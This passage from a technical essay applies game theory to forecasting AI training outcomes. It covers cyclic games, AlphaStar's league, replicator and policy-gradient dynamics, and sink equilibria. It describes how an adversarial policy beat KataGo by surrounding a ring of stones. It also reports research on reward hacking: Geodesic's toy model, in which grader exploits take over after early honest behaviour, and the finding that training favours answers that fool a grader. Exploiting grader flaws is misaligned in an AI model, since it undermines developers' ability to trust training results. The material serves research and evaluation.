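They then tested the method by hiding a fifth of the results in various games and predicting them. In a purely cyclic game, Elo's average squared error was 0.079, while a single disc game's was close to zero. The gain was also large in two small games from the theory literature: Blotto, in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck.

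The cyclic part affects what can be forecast. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that when such a game has an equilibrium in which every strategy survives, the population orbits that equilibrium under the replicator equation, repeatedly returning close to where it started. In that case no system wins in the long run, so a forecaster would have to predict the set of systems the population cycles among, which is close to what game theorists call a sink equilibrium.

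### Do real games look like spinning tops?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles fade among strong players, which would make forecasting easier. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The worst players lose to everybody, so the bottom is a point. In the middle there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Near the top only a few styles remain, and skill decides most games.

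The researchers sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. The players were search programs that looked different distances ahead and had different random seeds, and some of them were trying to lose. To measure width, the amount of cycling at each skill level, the researchers solved the payoff table, set aside the players used in the equilibrium as the first cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players. Larger clusters mean more cycling. The clusters were largest at middling skill in all the games that people play for fun. Blotto and Kuhn poker did not follow this pattern, and in Blotto the clusters kept growing with skill.

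Human games give some support. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) grouped the players in over one billion online games by rating. Cycling was greatest near the most common ratings and declined above and below them. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues studied only strong chess players, rated 2,200 or more, and found the game entirely ranked after they excluded pairs with too few matches. Professional StarCraft II, a strategy video game, looked less ranked than chess.

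The rules of a game cannot establish whether it has a narrow top, meaning few cycles among its strongest strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones in a pattern that encodes its own number. Once both numbers are known, each player looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and the other one resigns. The winner of each pairing can be assigned arbitrarily, so the results can form a cycle. These strategies are very weak and nobody would train one, but they show that evidence for a narrow top has to come from sampling strategies. That evidence depends on which strategies are sampled. A sample of search programs that all try to play well in the same way may miss a strategy designed to beat one particular champion.

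The shape of a game also affects how large a population training needs. In a further experiment, each new player had to beat the population on average before replacing its oldest member. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a certain size, which depended on the game, almost all runs reached the strongest strategy. No population was large enough in the disc game, while one player was enough in a purely ranked game.

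### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large-scale attempt to manage cycles is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They found that an agent trained by plain self-play could learn to beat its latest opponent and lose the ability to beat an older one. They therefore kept past agents in a league and had current agents keep playing against them. They also trained "exploiters", some to find weaknesses in the current main agents and others to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters did not have to be good at the game, because their purpose was to expose weaknesses that the main agents could then learn to fix.

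AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The payoff table for the league's 900 agents also has the spinning-top shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The earliest agents lose to almost everyone because the developers trained all later agents to beat them, and the cycles appear once the exploiters join. The table therefore describes how AlphaStar developed and may be a poor guide to StarCraft II itself.

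### Amateurs, Go programs and an attacker in between

Even when a system is far stronger than any human, as Go programs had been for years by 2023, it isn't safe to forecast that it will beat an opponent trained specifically against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading open-source program. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late.

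The attacker is bad at Go in general. Human amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle includes one of the strongest players in the world, in a game where cycles were expected to be rare at the top level. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and a strong human player learned to carry it out unaided. A table of results between leading Go programs would not have revealed the cycle, however many games it contained.

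Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. They trained KataGo on positions from the attack, ran repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other, and changed the type of neural network the program used. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. The repeated rounds resemble the loop in policy-space response oracles, but several of them did not produce a defender that could resist the next attacker. More training might have produced one, so the result does not prove that the weakness is permanent. For a forecast, though, the fact that a system was retrained on a known attack is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

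### Self-play with language models

The same scheme applies to SPIRAL and Digital Red Queen, the language-model experiments described earlier. SPIRAL trained a model against its current self, as in ordinary self-play. Its games included tic-tac-toe, where Czarnecki and colleagues found a narrow top, and Kuhn poker, where they found none. The model's better scores on reasoning tests can't show that it would beat an opponent trained to exploit it, because those tests include no such opponent.

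Digital Red Queen is closer to fictitious play, since each new Core War program had to face all the earlier champions. Its test was also better, because the human-written programs used to judge the champions took no part in the evolution. The champions became more general over many rounds, as we would expect with a growing population of opponents if the game has a spinning-top structure.

The winners of separate runs are similar, which makes the outcome easier to predict. But the outcome may not last, because similar systems may share a weakness, as the Go programs did, and an attacker who found it could beat them all.

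### The strategy nobody listed

Maynard Smith and Parker's warning that stability holds only against a specified list applies to every table in this section. Wellman and colleagues give an example in which adding strategies makes the forecast worse until the very last one. The game has four strategies, and the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
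|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

With only strategy 1 on the list, everyone plays it and earns 1, while a newcomer with strategy 4 would earn 4, a gain of 3. Adding strategy 2 changes the prediction to 2 and raises the newcomer's gain to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises the gain to 5, and it falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added. A researcher adding strategies in this order would see the prediction change each time, but could not tell from the table that the error was largest just before strategy 4 was added. Training a best reply to strategy 1 would have found strategy 4 at once, which is the reason for steps 4 and 5 of the loop.

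Researchers can try to list every strategy when the strategies are very simple. Wolfram does this with small programs, going through all the possible machines of a given size. This soon becomes infeasible. Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of distinct pure strategies even in tic-tac-toe at more than 10⁵⁶⁷, so no list of language models will ever be complete.

After solving the payoff table, a forecaster can test the prediction by having a separate team train attackers against the predicted winner. The team works within a stated budget, and its attackers may play badly against every other system. The forecast should then list the systems, the number of games per pairing, and the amount of training that went into the attackers. A prediction that A will displace B and C is much stronger if attackers trained against A for a month could not beat it than if nobody tried.

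## Choosing an equation for how training shifts behaviour

A payoff table shows which systems do well against which, but not how quickly one replaces another. Forecasters usually estimate that speed with the replicator equation. The equation describes some learning algorithms exactly, but it can predict that a rare behaviour will spread fifty or more times as fast as it actually does under ordinary policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning on language models.

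### Deriving the replicator equation

Suppose a population contains nᵢ copies of strategy i, and each copy produces new ones at a rate equal to its payoff, uᵢ. Then nᵢ grows at the rate uᵢnᵢ, and the whole population, N, grows at the rate ūN, where ū is the average payoff. Differentiating the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N gives the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

In a game, each uᵢ depends on the current shares, so it changes as they do.

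Suppose the payoffs of two strategies differ by a fixed gap s, and let x be the share of the better one. The average payoff is (1 − x)s below the better strategy's, so dx/dt = x(1 − x)s. The log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), equal ln(n₁/n₂), so they grow at the constant rate s. They are −4.6 at a share of 1%, zero at 50% and 4.6 at 99%, so the better strategy takes 4.6/s units of time to go from 1% to 50%, and the same again to reach 99%.

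### Learning rules that follow the equation

The equation can also describe a single learner if xᵢ is the probability that it chooses action i. The simplest case is Cross learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes it in a survey of such correspondences. After an action earns a payoff u between 0 and 1, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction αu of the way towards 1. If there are two actions, let x be the probability of picking the first. Picking the first raises x by αu₁(1 − x), and picking the second lowers x by αu₂x. The average change in x is αx(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂), as in the replicator equation. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that the randomness averages out over any fixed period as α shrinks.

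Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, needs the payoffs of all actions, including those the learner did not take. It multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηu), where η is the step size and u is the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The log-odds of one action over another therefore rise by ηs per round, where s is the first action's payoff minus the second's. The replicator equation is the limit of this rule for small steps, as *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) notes.

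Hedge is a no-regret learning algorithm. Regret is the total the learner would have earned by playing the best single action every round, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponents do. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in matching pennies, where the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Always playing tails would earn an average of 0.2 per round, so over a long match a no-regret learner must earn at least about that much.

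Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of learning rules. In each round, the learner picks the mix of actions that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. Without the penalty, it would switch entirely to whichever action had the highest total payoff so far. If the penalty is the sum of xᵢ ln xᵢ, where xᵢ is the probability of action i, the rule is Hedge, and its continuous-time version is the replicator equation. Other penalties lead to other equations, according to *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021).

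### Why policy gradient is slower

Policy gradient changes a model's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward. A softmax policy gives each strategy a score θᵢ, called a logit, and chooses it with probability xᵢ, which is proportional to e^θᵢ. To reproduce the replicator equation, training would have to change θᵢ at the rate uᵢ − ū, where uᵢ is the strategy's expected reward and ū is the policy's average reward. Hennes and colleagues show that policy gradient changes it at the rate xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) instead. The extra xᵢ appears because changing the score of a strategy the model rarely uses has little effect on the model's expected reward.

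With two strategies, the better one's score rises at the rate x(1 − x)s and the other's falls at the same rate. The log-odds therefore grow at 2x(1 − x)s. At a share of 50%, this is half the replicator rate. At 1% it is 0.0198s, about fifty times slower. Solving both equations for a payoff gap of 1 gives the time the better strategy needs to reach a share of 50%:

| Starting share | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
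|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 5,009 |

Making a strategy ten times rarer at the start adds 2.3 units to the time it takes to reach 50% under the replicator equation, but multiplies that time by almost ten under policy gradient. Slow early growth is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will stay rare. Under policy gradient, a strategy that starts at 1% takes 54 units to reach 50%, and almost half of that time is over before it reaches 2%. A forecaster who assumed that its log-odds would keep growing at their initial rate would predict 232 units, more than four times the actual time.

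Natural policy gradient removes the extra factor xᵢ. It measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters. Raising a rare strategy's score barely alters the probabilities, so the method takes a larger step there. For a softmax policy, this exactly cancels xᵢ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result by penalising each update for its distance from the current policy.

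Hennes and colleagues tested the difference in their matching pennies example, adding a third action that always loses. Policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched to tails, the policy-gradient learner almost never played tails, so it was slow to start playing it again. The researchers also trained neural networks on three small card games, reversing the rewards during training, and policy gradient worked better there with a one-line change that drops the extra factor.

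Removing the factor makes updates noisier than those of plain policy gradient when the learner only sees the payoffs of actions it tries, as *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows. A strategy with a 1% share turns up in one sample out of a hundred, so each appearance has to count a hundred times as much.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, falls between the replicator equation and plain policy gradient. It divides the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when almost every answer fails. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and 1% are correct, the log-odds of a correct answer grow at a rate of about 0.2 in large groups. That is a fifth of the rate under the replicator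 equation, compared with a fiftieth under plain policy gradient.

Researchers sometimes conflate these rules. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that policy gradient reduces to the replicator equation once the noise averages out. This is not true of a plain softmax policy, because of the factor xᵢ. Even so, the two rules often lead to the same outcome. With two strategies in one population, they differ only in speed, and *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a proof that evolutionarily stable strategies are also stable under softmax policy gradient. The replicator equation is therefore more reliable for predicting where such training ends than how long it takes.

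### When a head start beats a higher payoff

With three or more strategies, the order in which they rise can change as well. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, modelled a system that can attempt a task honestly for an average reward of 0.8, exploit a flaw in the grading for a reward of 1, or fail and get 0. If it starts with 10% honest attempts, 1% exploits and 89% failures, the average reward is 0.09. Under policy gradient, the score for honest attempts then rises at 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071 and the score for exploits at 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009, so honest attempts become more common relative to exploits even though their reward is lower. Under the replicator equation, exploits would become more common relative to honest attempts from the first step.

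In Geodesic's simulations, models that started with few exploits learned the honest solution first, but exploits took over if training went on long enough. A developer could therefore stop training while the model looked honest, then train the next version for longer and get one that uses exploits.

Policy gradient also favours the more common of two strategies that earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, a 60:40 split between them would stay constant. Under policy gradient, the ratio grows for as long as both earn more than the average reward. Geodesic's example is a model that completes coding tasks while feeling either happy or distressed. If both states earn the same reward, training amplifies whichever was more common at the start. The same applies to two motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Geodesic stresses that these are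 toy models and do not prove that language models behave this way.

### Exploration as mutation

A learner that only copies successful strategies can never discover one whose share is zero. Mutation supplies new variants in biology, and exploration plays a similar role in reinforcement learning.

In Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the value of each action. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus, in tasks with several steps, the discounted value of the best next action. It also needs a rule for choosing actions based on these estimates. An epsilon-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but acts at random a small fraction of the time. A Boltzmann learner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where a higher temperature, τ, means more exploration.

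Garrido-Merchán shows that when all the estimates update together, the small-step limit of Boltzmann Q-learning is the replicator equation divided by the temperature τ, plus a term that pulls the actions' shares towards equality. With two actions whose payoffs differ by s, the log-odds L of choosing the better one change at the rate s/τ − L, so they settle at s/τ. If the payoff gap is 1, the better action ends up with 88% of the choices at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.25, whereas its share would approach 100% under the replicator equation alone.

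Farzulla proves that when payoffs are fixed and mutation spreads evenly over all types, the population reaches the same mix from every starting point, and fitter types are more common in it. In a game, however, exploration can favour the outcome with lower payoffs. Suppose a hare hunter always earns 3, while a stag hunter earns 4 if the other player also hunts stags and 1 otherwise. Under the replicator equation, stag hunting takes over if more than two-thirds of the population hunts stags at the start. Garrido-Merchán instead calculates how often each outcome occurs when players keep revising their choices with some noise, which causes occasional mistakes. At a moderate level of noise, both hunt hares 85% of the time and stags 12% of the time. With less noise, both hunt hares more than 99.9% of the time, because a hare hunter still earns 3 when the other player makes a mistake.

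### Chance in small populations

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which a better strategy never dies out by chance. The Moran model is a standard model of a finite population. At each step, it replaces a randomly chosen individual with a copy of one chosen with probability proportional to fitness. If one individual in a population of 100 has a strategy that makes it 10% fitter than the rest, that strategy takes over only 9% of the time and otherwise dies out.

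Training on samples has a similar effect. A strategy with a 1% share is absent from 85% of groups of 16 answers, and an update can't reward an answer the model didn't give. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift and show that its typical size falls with the square root of the group size. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with equal shares of two equally good strategies ended with very different shares, depending on which strategy the first few samples happened to contain. The runs differed less with larger groups and smaller steps.

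Noise in the scores can change which strategy wins. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models simple robots that meet in pairs, where the one with the higher score usually passes its strategy to the other. Suppose strategy A always scores 1, while B scores 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. B's average is twice as high, but A wins nine meetings out of ten and spreads. The robots in the model average their experience over time before comparing scores, which weakens this effect. Jung and colleagues also find that the population needs random changes of strategy to keep adapting, because copying removes the variety of strategies it depends on.

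Rudd-Jones and colleagues measured how far real learning algorithms depart from the replicator equation in four two-player games. Simple Q-learning and policy gradient stayed close to it when the learning rate was small. Q-learning with neural networks sometimes strayed from it. Its cycles expanded in matching pennies, and some starting points in the prisoner's dilemma did not lead to the predicted mutual defection. Over eight runs per game, the spread of the learners' parameters late in training was 2.35 in matching pennies and 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma. Small differences between training paths also grew in matching pennies, but not in the other games. The learners settled down when there was no exploration at the end of training, but a small amount kept them cycling. A forecast for such a system should therefore come from many runs with the actual settings, and the equation is best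 used to explain what those runs have in common.

### Where large models depart from the equation

Some evidence suggests that the basic picture fits language models. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fairly stable during reinforcement learning, and that models improve mainly by using the successful patterns more often. This resembles selection among strategies with fixed payoffs. But the equation omits several features of large-scale training.

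Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, usually measuring the distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the penalty has strength β, a strategy's optimal log-odds under this penalty are its starting log-odds plus s/β, where s is its payoff gap. For a strategy that begins at 1% and has a payoff gap of 1, a penalty strength of 0.5 limits its share to 7%, while a strength of 0.1 lets it rise above 99%. The same reward can therefore leave a behaviour rare or make it nearly universal, depending on β, which the payoff table does not include.

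The equation also leaves out the side effects that arise because all of a model's strategies share one set of weights. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) calculates these from the overlap between two answers' gradients, the directions in parameter space that would make each answer more likely. Reinforcing one answer makes the other more likely if the overlap is positive and less likely if it is negative. On mathematics problems, the overlap was much larger between answers that used the same method than between answers that used different methods. The calculation also applies to answers from different tasks.

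Huang and colleagues connect this to a loss of variety. They prove that, under typical training settings, a model that keeps learning will probably concentrate almost all its answers to a question on one strategy. A fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this if rewards differ enough. In their experiments with two model families, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly under five common training recipes. They then prompted models with four different solution methods per problem and added a term that kept any one method from growing much faster than the others. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% under the best standard recipe. That is a gain of only about four problems out of 30. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the gain was 32.6 percentage points. The prompts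 alone made little difference, which suggests that the gains came from the balancing.

Rad and colleagues find that random errors in the reward don't change the outcome of training as long as the grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it passes 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.5, and training ends in the same place but takes roughly twice as long as with an error-free grader. If the difference is negative, wrong answers take over. In their programming experiments, accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. The result doesn't cover a strategy that reliably fools the grader. Training will favour such a strategy because it has a higher payoff.

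The payoffs also change when the tasks do. Once a model answers a question correctly every time, all the answers in a group score the same and the question no longer affects training. Developers then add harder questions, on which different strategies may do best. The forecaster has to measure the payoffs again after each change. Strategies that became rare in one phase will be slow to recover in the next.

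It is still unclear how smoothly training proceeds. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found in 13 language models that the most important part of the parameter change follows a straight line. Extending that line from early in training kept more than 96% of the final reasoning performance. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), by contrast, a network learning to move around a grid went through sudden transitions from simple strategies to complex ones. Both can be true, since a steady change in parameters can produce a sudden change in behaviour. A forecaster can check whether an equation suits a run by fitting it to the early checkpoints and testing it on the later ones.

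All of these methods depend on the strategies that the starting model already uses. Rad and colleagues point out that a strategy with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, and that among equally correct strategies, the one that was most common at the start wins. A forecast therefore needs the starting shares as well as the payoffs, and small shares take many samples to measure. A forecaster would have to sample about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a strategy with a share of 0.01%.

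## Working out where the process ends up

Once a forecaster has the payoffs, the starting shares and an equation for how the shares change, the next step is to calculate where the shares end up. Sometimes they never settle, as in some of the disc games described earlier.

### Rock-paper-scissors without a winner

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1, a loss costs c and a draw pays nothing. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock then earns s − cp, and the other two payoffs have the same form. The product of the three shares measures how balanced the population is. It is largest when each strategy has a third, and it falls to zero if any of them dies out. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of this product changes at the rate

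(1 − c) × (1 − 3(rp + ps + sr))

The second factor is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so the direction of change depends only on c.

If a loss subtracts exactly as much as a win adds, c is 1 and the product of the shares never changes, so the shares cycle forever. Starting from 60% rock and 20% each of paper and scissors, every share swings between 13% and 60%, but each averages exactly one-third over a full cycle. Each share returns to its starting value after a cycle, so each strategy's average payoff over the cycle must equal the population's, which is zero. Rock's payoff is s − p, so scissors and paper must have equal average shares, and the same argument applies to the other pairs.

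If a loss subtracts 2 points, the product of the three shares shrinks and the shares spiral outward. Nearly everyone plays rock for a while, then paper, then scissors, and each phase eventually lasts about twice as long as the one before, so even the average shares over time never settle. At the end of a late rock phase, rock has dominated for 57% of the time so far, scissors for 29% and paper for 14%. At the end of the next phase, paper has dominated for 57% of the time. If a loss subtracts less than a win adds, the shares spiral inward to one-third each.

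In a finite population, the outward spiral ends when chance wipes out a strategy that has become rare. If paper dies out first, rock takes over, because the only strategy left against it is scissors, which it beats. One run produces a clear winner, but a second run of the same process could produce a different one.

### What guarantees about averages leave open

Many theorems about learning in games concern averages over time. They usually involve coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of strategies under which no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others played as before. If every player uses a no-regret learning rule, the observed frequencies of strategy combinations approach the set of such distributions, because no regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned more. In two-player zero-sum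 games, each player's average strategy also approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Outside zero-sum games, the no-regret guarantee allows players to keep using strategies that are worse than an available alternative against every opponent. Take the version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss scores −2, and add a faulty copy of each strategy that wins, loses and draws exactly as the original does but scores 0.1 less every time. Suppose two players always play the same faulty copy as each other, using each of the three a third of the time. Every game is a draw, so each player averages −0.1. A player who switched to always playing ordinary rock, paper or scissors would win, lose and draw equally often and average −0.33, so neither player has any regret. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the faulty copies would die out if the originals were present.

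The guarantee also doesn't determine what happens on a given day. Milionis and colleagues point out that it can hold whether daily play diverges, repeats itself or is chaotic. To predict which model will lead in a particular month, a forecaster needs a different kind of result.

### The impossibility theorem

A better learning rule might be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Milionis and colleagues prove that, in a strong sense of "reach", no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule can do so. Memoryless means that the next mix of strategies depends only on the current one, as it does in the replicator equation. Their proof uses this two-player game from 1986, with the row player's payoff first:

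| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria. Written as (row, column), they are (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each cell differs from the next in only one player's choice, and that player earns the same in both, so any mix of the two is also an equilibrium. The last cell connects to the first in the same way, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

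No continuous rule can draw the players onto this loop from every starting point. The set of all possible mixes is a solid four-dimensional shape with no holes, while the loop has a hole in the middle. A continuous flow cannot pull the solid shape onto the loop without tearing it, just as it cannot pull a solid disc onto its rim. The proof makes this exact with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the holes in a set that a system settles into. An attractor that drew in the whole space would have the same index as the space, but the loop has a different one.

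The result extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the set of approximate equilibria still has a hole until ε is at least 0.09. The failure also occurs in slightly altered versions of the game, so it does not depend on an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

The theorem applies only to a strict definition of reaching equilibrium, which requires the Nash equilibria to be exactly the "chain recurrent" states, meaning those the system can return to with arbitrarily small nudges. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) observe that a very simple rule, which picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, meets a weaker standard in every game. This rule fails the strict test in the game above. Small nudges could carry the players along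 the loop to another equilibrium, from which they would cross the gap and begin again, so the states in the gap would recur without being equilibria.

There are two further exceptions. Rules that involve randomness can reach approximate equilibria almost surely. The simple rule passes the strict test in non-degenerate games, which make up almost all games and have no exact coincidences of the kind that produced the loop.

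The simple rule is hard to use because it requires finding the equilibrium first. That problem is PPAD-complete, which means that a solution always exists but probably no algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time. Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step of the rule is just as hard. Each step points along a line that passes through the equilibrium, and the researchers give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute the step would therefore also be a fast way to find the equilibrium. A more elaborate rule, which divides the space into slabs and heads for a different equilibrium in each, is also intractable under standard assumptions.

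They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium. They prove this for rules that come with an easily computed score that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. They explain that the full conjecture is hard to prove because the usual method would be to query an unknown rule at various points and work out the equilibrium from its outputs, but a rule could take tiny steps that reveal nothing about the equilibrium and still converge.

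Each step of a training algorithm requires little computation, so a forecaster can't assume that training will find a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Two-player zero-sum games are easier. Ordinary learning rules often cycle in them, but modified rules such as optimistic mirror descent provably converge, so whether to predict endless cycles depends on which algorithm the developer uses.

### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

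A preference graph is another way to describe the long run. It has a point for every combination of pure strategies. When two combinations differ only in one player's choice, an arrow leads to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all paths lead to mutual defection, which is a sink equilibrium with a single member. In matching pennies, the arrows cycle through all four combinations, which together form one sink equilibrium.

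A game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 falls between these extremes. In one version, two companies, a leader and a copier, each offer product 1, 2 or 3. The copier earns 1 if they offer the same product. The leader earns 1 if its product is one step ahead of the copier's, with product 1 counting as one step ahead of product 3. Both lose 1 if the copier is one step ahead, and all other payoffs are zero. If both offer product 1, the leader moves to 2, the copier follows, the leader moves to 3, and so on through six combinations until both are back at product 1. Arrows lead into this cycle from the other three combinations, but none lead out.

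In the only Nash equilibrium, both companies choose at random with equal probabilities, and each earns nothing on average. On the cycle, one company or the other is always earning 1. Under the replicator equation, play generally moves away from the equilibrium and towards the cycle. A forecaster who predicted the Nash equilibrium would be wrong about both the behaviour and the profits.

In 2019 Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras suggested that sink equilibria could serve as a proxy for the attractors of the replicator equation. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames then proved that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so there are finitely many attractors. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one. That would have been useful, because sink equilibria are easy to compute from a payoff table.

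### Why the arrows can mislead

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* by finding games in which two sink equilibria lie inside a single attractor. Each arrow in a preference graph represents a change by only one player, but under the replicator equation all the players shift together, which can take them to places that no path of arrows reaches.

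One of their examples contains a smaller game in which each of three players earns 1 if an odd number of them choose their second strategy, and 0 otherwise. Start where all three choose their first strategy. Any one player gains by switching, and after that nobody in the smaller game wants to move, so no path of arrows leads to the combination in which all three have switched. But suppose all three use the second strategy with the same small probability w. The replicator equation then becomes

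dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so w rises towards one-half. It would stop there, but any small push upward sends it on to 1. In the full game, the starting combination belongs to one sink equilibrium and the final combination to another, so any attractor that contains the first sink equilibrium must also contain the second. A forecaster relying on the arrows would have predicted two separate long-run outcomes, even though small disturbances can carry the population from one to the other.

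Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a starting point a local source. It belongs to a sink equilibrium, but within some smaller part of the game every player gains by leaving it. They also give a test that rules out the problem in two-player games. Two strategies for each player form a set of four combinations, and the forecaster finds every such set with exactly three combinations in the sink equilibrium. One of those three differs from the fourth in both players' choices. If the two players' gains and losses from leaving that combination don't add up to a net gain in any of these sets, the sink equilibrium and the mixes it supports form an attractor. Zero-sum games pass this test, as does the game of copier and leader.

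### What a ranking of outcomes can determine

A preference graph records which outcomes each player prefers, but not by how much. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) works out what can be predicted from this information alone. Its results cover the follow-the-regularised-leader family, which includes the replicator equation.

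Rankings always narrow down the possibilities. If a set of states is stable, no player can gain by moving from one of its pure combinations to a combination outside it. So when the arrows connect every combination in the game to every other, no smaller region can be an attractor.

In some cases, the ranking of payoffs is enough to determine which outcomes are stable. Suppose the forecaster limits each player to some of its strategies. The resulting smaller game is stable exactly when every move out of it would lower the payoff of the player making the move. The simplest case is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every player would lose by changing its strategy. Strict equilibria are the only single points that attract all nearby play under this family of rules. A forecaster therefore doesn't need exact payoffs to confirm that a strict equilibrium will survive small disturbances, as long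 as the measurements put the payoffs in the right order.

For sets of other shapes, rankings of outcomes may not be enough to establish stability. Abbadi and colleagues construct a three-player game with a set that no profitable move leaves, yet play that begins near the set drifts away. They offer a test based on payoffs, called resilience to aggregate deviations, and prove that any set that passes is stable. They note that developers often turn a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards. Two reward schemes that agree on the ranking can lead to different long-run behaviour, so a forecaster has to know the numbers as well as the ranking.

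The arrows can also be enough for cycles. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the size of the payoff differences. This covers the copier and the leader, and also a three-player game by James Jordan for which earlier proofs needed special assumptions about the payoffs.

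Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a test for cycles that have arrows leading out. It uses best-response dynamics, in which each player moves towards the strategy with the highest accumulated payoff. Between switches, accumulated payoffs grow linearly, so a full lap of the cycle multiplies the list of payoffs by a fixed matrix. Nearby play converges to the same pattern over repeated laps if one growth factor of this matrix exceeds 1 and is larger than all the others, provided that the corresponding path follows the cycle and spends some time at every step. They prove that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation, so the same calculation works for both.

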